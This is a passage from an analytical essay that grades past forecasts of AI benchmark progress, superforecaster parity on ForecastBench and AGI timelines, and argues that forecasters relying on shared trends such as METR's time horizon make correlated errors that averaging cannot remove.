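| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
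|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3 | 67.5 |
| Hypermind | 64.1 | 72.5 |
| Steinhardt | 73 | 82 |
| Metaculus | 74 | similar to Steinhardt |
| Recent trend continues | 85.1 | 81.9 |
| **Outcome** | **69.6** | **86.4** |

Steinhardt's and Metaculus's forecasts were within about five points of the actual results on both benchmarks. The results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's distributions, which is a good result for two questions. He wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had.

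Neither of them had forecast in the first round, though. Hypermind is the only group with results from both rounds. Its error on MATH shrank from 37.6 points to 5.5, but its error on MMLU grew from 10.4 points to 13.9. The second MMLU forecast is hard to excuse, because Steinhardt had pointed out in July 2022 that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%, above Hypermind's median for the following summer, and Hypermind's forecasters had until mid-August to react. A participant in the contest suspected that Hypermind's forecasters were less informed than forecasters elsewhere, and that seeing the current score had pulled their forecasts down.

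According to Steinhardt's notes, MATH scores had risen 2.9 points a month between March 2021 and June 2022, almost entirely because of Minerva, and continuing at that rate would have given 85.1%. He guessed that progress would be 60% as fast, which gave 71%, then raised his forecast to 73% to bring it closer to the Metaculus median. This moved it further from the actual result. On MMLU, where progress had been steadier, extending the trend from the published record would have been as accurate as his forecast. His own extrapolation started from the hypothetical 74.2% and gave 89%, which was closer to the actual result than anyone's forecast.

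The second MATH result also depended on the contest's rules. The paper that reported the 69.6% described a better way of choosing among a model's answers, which scored about ten points higher but used training data that the contest didn't allow. If the contest had allowed that data, every median forecast in the table would have been too low on both benchmarks.

Steinhardt does not seem to have published grades for the 2024 and 2025 rounds. In July 2022, the Metaculus medians for June 2024 were 83% on MATH and 88% on MMLU. A version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% on MATH in August 2023, ten months before the forecast date, although readers disagreed about whether a model that used code should count.

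### The survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey provides the fullest set of graded forecasts made since 2023. The last column of the table shows the change the median forecaster expected as a percentage of the change that occurred. A figure below 100% means the median forecaster underestimated the change.

| Question | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of change foreseen |
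|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | about 0.6% | about 900% |

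Predicted progress averaged 90% of actual progress across the five benchmarks, so there was little overall bias. By comparison, forecasters in the first round of Steinhardt's contest predicted about 6 of the 43 points of progress on MATH, or 13%.

These shares depend on the starting values, some of which were too low. On Cybench, forecasters predicted 27 points of the 47-point gain from the score they were shown. A government institute had already measured 45%, and from that score forecasters predicted only 17 of 37 points, or 46%. On SWE-bench Verified, the record rose from 55% to 62% in December 2024, while the survey was open. Counting from 62% raises the predicted gain from 127% to 138% of the actual gain.

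Respondents' written explanations suggest why those two forecasts missed in opposite directions. Epoch AI found that many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, since skill at breaking into computers would invite scrutiny. Others called the benchmark hard without looking at the trend in its scores. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected companies to train specifically for the test and scores to keep climbing quickly until they neared the maximum. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and could not say why scores stopped at 81%.

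Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each quantity, and a little over a third did. If these respondents were well calibrated, about 80% of their intervals should contain the outcome.

| Question | Intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
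| Revenue | 57.7% |

For the five benchmarks, the average is 81%, which is very good. Over a hundred people answered each question, but each question has only one outcome, so this is closer to five tests of calibration than to several hundred. The revenue figure shows that the outcome surprised even many respondents who had left room for error. Companies' revenue grew almost fivefold from the corrected starting value, whereas many respondents had extrapolated twofold or threefold annual growth.

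Among the forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings, the median was on the wrong side of 50% only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Respondents who doubted that this rating would rise often argued that AI couldn't invent a truly new kind of threat, and Epoch AI agrees that it hadn't done so. But the rating could also rise if a model gave enough help to someone with only basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition.

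On public concern, forecasters did much worse than a forecast of no change. They expected a rise of about 1.5 percentage points, but the actual rise was less than 0.2. Some had expected lost jobs and worries about AI safety to bring a surge of attention. Epoch AI compared the result to economists' common complaint that technologists overestimate the importance of their own technology, though the revenue forecasts did not fit that pattern.

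The respondents were also unusual. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, whereas the equivalent year in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 2047. Three-quarters gave over a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. People who already expect fast progress will forecast well in a year of fast progress, whatever method they use. Yet even this group expected only about half of the actual revenue.

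### The survey for 2026

The AI Futures Project announced the second survey, which closed on January 25, 2026. The median forecasts do not seem to be public yet, so outsiders cannot score the group's accuracy.

Forecasts by individuals and traders suggest that 2026 has been harder to predict. Manifold's traders badly underestimated the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that she thought AI was passing her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted in January. She added that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

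Cotra overestimated nearly every benchmark in 2025. She used much the same approach in 2026, recording medians for quantities with a known trend, but her errors went in the opposite direction. The accuracy of the benchmark forecasts in the 2025 survey may therefore be partly due to the pace of progress that year. A forecaster who always expects the same steady progress would underestimate it in 2022, be about right in 2025 and underestimate it again in 2026.

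### When AI would match superforecasters

In one case, a trend line and a panel of people can be compared on nearly the same question. ForecastBench, which FRI runs, measures how accurately AI systems predict real events and compares them with superforecasters. Earlier tests used fixed sets of questions about past events, which become useless once newer models have learned the answers in training, according to *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), the paper that introduced ForecastBench. ForecastBench avoids this problem by continually adding questions about future events.

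Some of its questions come from data series, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often require judgment about a one-off event.

When FRI updated the benchmark in October 2025, it compared the results with two conflicting predictions of when AI would match top human forecasters. Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. FRI later put the question to its panel and published the panel's forecasts in February 2026.

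| Who | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Nate Silver | 2035 to 2040 |
| Tyler Cowen | 2026 or 2027 |
| People extending trend lines | 2026 or 2027 |
| FRI panel: median superforecaster | 2028 |
| FRI panel: median expert | 2030 |
| FRI panel: median member of the public | 2033 |

The trend forecast comes from Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which said in July 2026 that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to overtake the best humans in those years. A retrospective account is weaker evidence than a dated forecast, particularly when it is published just as the prediction seems to be coming true.

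Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. On questions from prediction markets, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which the institute had not seen any identified system do before.

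If that counts, the trend was right and the panel's medians were about two, four and seven years too late, even though the panelists had answered less than a year before the event. But the panel had forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score, and FRI reported only that it couldn't detect a difference. For Cassi AI's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would occur by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were around 0.15. When the scores are more uncertain, a slightly worse system is more likely to show no detectable difference.

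Good Judgment had raised several objections to the benchmark before FRI reported parity. It sells the services of superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but several of the points came from superforecasters on FRI's own panel:

- The superforecasters answered questions only once, in 2024, and AI systems now answer different ones. FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty, which adds uncertainty.
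- Many questions concern weather, sports or finance, where an AI's access to data helps it more than judgment would.
- FRI tests many systems every two weeks, so one of them may eventually beat the target by chance.
- The benchmark leaves out much of what superforecasters do, such as working in teams and updating a forecast as news arrives.

Good Judgment also noted that superforecasters were far ahead on the market questions, scoring 0.40 against 0.59 for the nearest AI (lower is better). This was true in early 2026, but by July they were no longer far ahead. The possibility that the top system won by luck also seems less worrying now that systems from several companies have similar scores. The old human baseline remains a serious problem. FRI listed it first among its caveats and planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in the fall of 2026.

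A commenter on FRI's October update had the opposite complaint. FRI compares each AI system with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. That median is usually more accurate than the group's typical member, so a system that ties with it may already be better than most of them.

Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids the old baseline. *FutureEval spring results* compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on 99 questions about events between January and May 2026, and the professionals still won. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, standard models were improving by about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, and good supporting software raised scores by as much as another nine months of progress would. Astral Codex Ten used such figures to estimate that the best systems scored about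 31 in July and the professionals 36, which implies that the systems will catch up around the start of 2027.

The two benchmarks therefore put the date when AI catches up about half a year apart, and both dates fall within the range the trend forecasters gave. Superforecasters came closer than the other two groups on the panel. In the 2022 tournament, they had expected slower progress on AI benchmarks than the experts did.

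### Why a later score can't just be set beside an earlier one

Forecasters foresaw 13% on MATH and 98% on FrontierMath, but the difference doesn't necessarily mean that forecasting improved enormously, even though the two cases look similar. Both benchmarks were new sets of difficult mathematics problems, and both groups of forecasters looked about a year ahead.

The comparison is misleading because the breakthroughs came at different times relative to the forecasts. Minerva raised the MATH record by more than 40 points on the last day of the forecast period. OpenAI announced o3 while people were still filling in AI Digest's survey, and the median FrontierMath forecast of those who had already answered was about 30 points too low, close to the 38-point miss on MATH. If OpenAI had announced o3 a month later, the results would have surprised AI Digest's respondents much as the 2022 results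 surprised earlier forecasters.

Other pairs of forecasts differ more in lead time. Participants in FRI's 2022 tournament forecast MATH and MMLU scores for 2024, while its current panel answered questions in April 2026 about the end of that year. The panel's lead time was less than half as long.

Later forecasters also had more data to extrapolate from. In mid-2021 there were hardly any MATH results beyond those for GPT-2 and GPT-3, so nobody could have drawn a useful trend line. They could have looked at other benchmarks, though. On LAMBADA, an earlier test of language models, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. By 2026 a forecaster could start from METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index. If forecasts improved because of these measures, the improvement is real, but it would not extend to questions that have no such measure.

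The forecasters also changed, from a paid crowd on Hypermind in 2021 to readers of an AI newsletter in 2024. AI Futures Project staff who chose to publish their results ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey, helped by their forecasts for Cybench and public concern. These results don't show how the same readers or staff would have done in 2021.

### A fair test

A better comparison would score forecasts from both periods against a mechanical forecast that faced the same difficulty. It could work like this:

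1. Choose the questions by a rule, such as every benchmark with at least three published records, and include revenue, prices and public opinion.
2. Take each forecast as it stood a fixed time before the outcome, say 12 months.
3. Calculate what a trend extrapolation would have predicted from the data available on that day.
4. Divide the forecaster's error by the trend's error, and compare the typical ratio before and after 2023.

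A ratio below 1 means that the forecaster beat the trend. In the second round of Steinhardt's contest, his ratio was 0.2 on MATH (an error of 3.4 points against the trend's 15.5) and about 1 on MMLU (4.4 against 4.5). Hypermind's was 0.4 on MATH and 3.1 on MMLU. The same trend rule was therefore much harder to beat on MMLU than on MATH, even within a single contest. For forecasts given as full distributions, the ratio would use the CRPS instead of the size of the error.

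The curve used to extrapolate has to be chosen in advance, because the choice can determine whether the extrapolation or the crowd's forecast is more accurate. The best score on OSWorld was 12.2% in April 2024 and 24.5% when AI Digest wrote its survey. If the second score dates from the end of December 2024, a straight line reaches 43% by the end of 2025, and an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100% reaches 54%. The outcome was 72.6%, so the crowd's forecast of 60% was closer than either. But if the second score dates from two months earlier, the S-shaped curve reaches 70%, which is much closer than the crowd's forecast.

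The test would also need outcomes from many different years, since 20 questions that all resolve in December 2025 provide little more evidence of general forecasting skill than five would.

Nobody seems to have run this comparison across the two periods. Prieto's analysis of lead time and FRI's comparison with a trend baseline each cover a single tournament. Neither Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 survey nor the organizers' summary compares the respondents' forecasts with a trend baseline.

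Some of the work would be easy, since anyone can apply a trend rule to the data that existed in 2021, and AI Digest recorded when each person answered. Finding out how today's forecasters would have done on the old questions is much harder, because they know the answers. AI forecasters have the same problem unless their training data ends before the outcome, and a model that old would not be using today's methods.

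## Shared trend lines and correlated error

Agreement among forecasters is a better reason to trust their dates when they could have been wrong in different ways. Many AI forecasts made since 2025 rely on the same few measurements, so one flawed measurement could make many of them wrong in the same direction.

### Why averaging helps less when errors are correlated

Suppose that n forecasters are equally good and unbiased, that each one's error has variance s², and that the errors of any two have correlation r. The sum of their errors then has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average forecast's error:

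s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding forecasters shrinks only the part that contains n. The rest, rs², comes from errors they have in common, and it stays the same however many people take part. The number of fully independent forecasters who would do equally well is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If ten forecasters' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), the variance of their average is s²/10 and they count as ten independent forecasters. At r = 0.8, the variance is 0.82s² and they count as about 1.2. If each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of two years, the error of the average has a standard deviation of about 8 months in the first case and 22 months in the second. Recruiting more people would hardly help, because at r = 0.8 even an infinite crowd counts as only 1.25 independent forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this effective number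 to Kish's 1965 work on survey samples.

*Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes Larrick and Soll's more intuitive explanation of why averaging helps. Two forecasters "bracket" the truth if one is too high and the other too low. Suppose they predict 2028 and 2032. If the event happens in 2030, each is off by two years, but their average is exactly right. If it happens in 2026, they are off by two and six years, and their average is off by four, the same as their mean error. The average forecast's error is never larger than the forecasters' mean error, and it is smaller only when some forecasts fall on each side of the truth.

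Even professionals' forecasts often don't scatter evenly around the true value. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) tested this on the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's long-running survey of economic forecasters and rejected the hypothesis that individual errors are symmetric.

Shared information also affects how confident a group should be. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each sees evidence that raises her probability to 70%. Someone who knew all their evidence should say about 84% if the two pieces are independent, but only 70% if both forecasters read the same chart. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that an average gives shared information the right weight and private information too little. The Metaculus Prediction pushes the crowd's probabilities away from 50%, which helps if forecasters know different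 things but overstates the evidence if they mostly know the same things.

### Who relies on which trend

Other forecasters now use METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's capability index as forecasting questions, inputs and units of measurement. The table lists some of the main examples from 2026.

| Forecaster | Subject of the forecast | Use of the shared measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January | AI progress by the end of the year | Time horizon and Epoch AI's index were two of the questions |
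| *METR Time Horizons* | AGI | Growth of the time horizon suggested a median wait of three years |
| FRI's expert panel, April | 80% time horizon at the end of the year | Question, with METR's latest value shown |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research | METR's tasks served as the yardstick for easier-to-check tasks |
| Lifland and colleagues, August | Automated Coder | Time horizon was one of three anchors, and the model expressed capability on Epoch AI's scale |
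| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic |
| Davidson, November | Whether automated research will accelerate | The same METR estimate, with Epoch AI's index as the measure of capability |

METR's work appears in every row of the table. Its report on Anthropic is separate from its time horizon, but the report's main public evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Even Naam, who rejects extrapolations of the time horizon, used Epoch AI's index to estimate the horizons he was criticizing.

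The time horizon also reaches people who don't make forecasts. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report and suggests it to anyone who has time to follow only one indicator. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

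Witkin thinks this popularity is undeserved, partly because METR's human testers often worked outside their specialty. He suspects that specialists would finish the long tasks much faster but the very short ones in about the same time. If so, the true horizon has grown more slowly than METR estimated, and forecasts that extend METR's trend will tend to give dates that are too early. Averaging these forecasts wouldn't remove the error, because they share it.

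The people involved also overlap. Lifland helped start Samotsvety, is a lead author of the AI Futures Project's model, and rules on the answers to AI Digest's survey questions. Romeo Dean co-wrote *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's November update, and the report on AI Digest's first survey. Cotra publishes her own forecasts and works at METR, though she says she did not work on its Anthropic report or see the unredacted version.

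Forecasters also read each other's drafts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and METR's Megan Kinniment for comments or discussion. Cotra's November post on METR's report thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland, as well as Ryan Greenblatt for help with modeling. Such comments catch mistakes, but they can also pass an assumption from one forecast to the next. Agreement among these forecasters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would be.

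For example, two early analyses of METR's report, one by Tadepalli and one by Cotra, showed how AI assistance could account for the whole acceleration. Both relied on the same figure, that AI made Anthropic's staff 12 times as fast. That figure came from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli also used Greenblatt's model of research, and Greenblatt had helped Cotra with hers.

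### Were the three anchors independent?

In August 2026, Kokotajlo saw the agreement of three methods as a reason to be more confident about when an Automated Coder would arrive. With his estimates, the AI Futures Project's model gave about the same date whether it was anchored to time horizon, coding uplift or company revenue. He wrote in the project's update that the methods had done so "independently", meaning that he had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they would produce.

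The methods use partly separate data. METR times people on set tasks, staff at AI companies report uplift, and revenue depends on what customers spend. A mistake in METR's human times, for example, would not affect revenue.

But Kokotajlo chose the parameters for all three methods, so any unconscious bias toward an early date could affect them all. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reviews research that found that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging estimates from different people.

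Kokotajlo's co-authors had the same three methods, and their final forecasts for an Automated Coder were far apart, according to Lifland and colleagues.

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

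Some of the 26-month gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians comes from adjustments they made outside the model. Still, who chose the parameters seems to have mattered more than which anchor he used.

The methods also share a capability scale and a forecast of future growth. Each anchor helps determine how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder, and the model then calculates when AI will reach that level. In August, the model put current AI at 161 points on Epoch AI's scale, rising by 15 points a year. In this simplified example with invented requirements, growth either stays at 15 points a year or increases to 22.

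| Method | Points required | Wait at 15 a year | Wait at 22 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 185 | 19 months | 13 months |
| B | 190 | 23 months | 16 months |
| C | 195 | 27 months | 19 months |

If growth speeds up, all three dates will be six to eight months too late. The methods agreed to within eight months, but that agreement did not reveal the error they shared.

Kokotajlo also mentioned a fourth method, stretching *AI 2027*'s calendar to match the actual pace of events. It gave similar dates, which he called an "interesting convergence". But he had co-written the scenario, and the predictions that he and Lifland graded to estimate that pace included some about revenue, uplift and time horizons. The fourth method therefore reused much of the evidence behind the other three.

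The variance formula gives a rough estimate of how much agreement among three equally uncertain methods should increase confidence. Averaging the methods would reduce the typical error by 42% if their errors were independent, by 18% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and by only 7% if the correlation were 0.8. Kokotajlo made his forecast only "slightly more confident" than the model's, which is reasonable if the correlation is high, but nobody has measured the correlation.

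Very close agreement between methods can be a sign that their errors are correlated. If each method's error has a standard deviation of 12 months, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the earliest and latest of the three dates will be about 20 months apart on average. With a correlation of 0.8, the average gap is only about nine months. Changing a single input of the simple uplift method could move its date by four months to almost two years, so three independent methods would seldom give what Kokotajlo called "basically the same answer".

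In November, METR's report implied that AI speeds up its own development much more than even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had predicted. The model handles this speedup in much the same way whichever anchor it uses, so comparing the anchors could not have revealed a mistake there. After the report, all the authors moved their dates earlier.

The revised dates are also forecasts, so nobody knows yet whether the August dates were too late. But the new forecasts are, if anything, less independent than the three anchors. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which pointed to 2027, and nearly all the recent data they used came from one company.

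### When a shared trend is worth the risk

Forecasters could make their errors less correlated by ignoring the trend, but the errors might also become much larger. If ten forecasters use the same trend, and their errors each have a standard deviation of six months and a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 5.4 months. If ten others ignore the trend and have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of two years, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 7.6 months.

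This point is more than theoretical because simple extrapolation has done well. In FRI's 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat it. Nardo attributes the best AI forecasters' records on capabilities largely to taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo adds that such methods either don't apply to political change or give the wrong answer, and that politics will increasingly determine what happens with AI.

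Forecasters who ignore the trend can also make correlated errors. When FRI asked what METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026, the median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public were all well below the recent trend and probably much too low. All three groups had seen the same starting value and may have stayed too close to it.

People who accept the same trend can also draw different conclusions from it. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* extends METR's original seven-month doubling time and projects that AI will complete year-long tasks in 2031, whereas *METR Time Horizons* cites faster recent growth as a sign that AGI may be about three years away. Redwood Research estimated that time horizons on typical internal tasks at AI companies were shorter than METR's by a factor of two or three, while Naam put the gap at a factor of 33 or more. Different models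 and success rates may explain part of that disagreement.

Readers also disagreed about METR's Anthropic report. Lifland and colleagues took it as a sign that AI will soon automate AI research, whereas nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from training models to reason, not from AI doing research.

Errors are therefore probably most correlated in forecasts of the trend itself, such as the time horizon at the end of the year. AGI dates also depend on judgments that differ between forecasters, so errors in those dates should be less correlated. Researchers can measure how correlated the errors are for short-term forecasts long before they can for AGI dates.

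### Ways to reduce correlated error

The simplest remedy is to have people record a forecast before they see anyone else's. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) cites an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which seeing other people's estimates made participants' estimates more correlated and could make the crowd less accurate. But discussion can also correct an outdated starting value or a misread question. A group can get independent forecasts and still benefit from discussion by recording forecasts before and after it, then later scoring the two sets separately.

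The AI Futures Project could do something similar by having a different person choose the parameters for each anchor, without seeing the dates that the others produce. If one person has to choose them all, it may help to start each estimate from a different premise. Herzog and Hertwig found in 2009 that this increased the benefit of averaging a person's own estimates. But neither remedy helps much if everyone still relies on the same measurement, such as METR's trend, because all the estimates will share any error in it.

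Separate data can expose correlated errors. Tadepalli compared the 12x figure from Anthropic's polls with a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using its best AI. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Using Greenblatt's model, Tadepalli calculated that these answers imply AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. An uplift of 7x would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models.

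The comparison is imperfect because the answers come from different companies, and because OpenAI asked about replacing its best AI with GPT-5.2. That older model was already useful, so the answers to OpenAI's question leave out whatever help it provided. But the gap between 1.3x and 12x is so large that forecasters who relied only on Anthropic's polls should have been much less certain.

A third remedy is to measure how correlated forecasters' past errors have been. This means comparing each pair's signed errors on many resolved questions, using a common scale, to see how often and how far both missed in the same direction. An ordinary correlation coefficient isn't enough, because it subtracts each forecaster's average error first. If two forecasters were always about ten points too low, their errors could have zero correlation, even though the average of their forecasts would also be about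 ten points too low.

Reliable estimates of how closely forecasters' errors are correlated also require many questions. AI Digest's 2025 survey asked about seven quantities. If two respondents' errors on seven questions had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.9. With about 100 unrelated questions, it would run from 0.34 to 0.63. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for the main groups that forecast AI.

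Correlated error is easier to measure among AI forecasters, which can answer thousands of questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites two 2025 studies which found that different language models make correlated errors, and that the correlation is higher among more capable models. Systems that combine several models' forecasts, as Cassi AI's does, may therefore gain less from combining them as the models improve.

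Human forecasters can pick up these errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI assistance as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult the same source. Recording forecasts before any discussion wouldn't prevent this, because people who haven't seen each other's forecasts could all have asked the same model.
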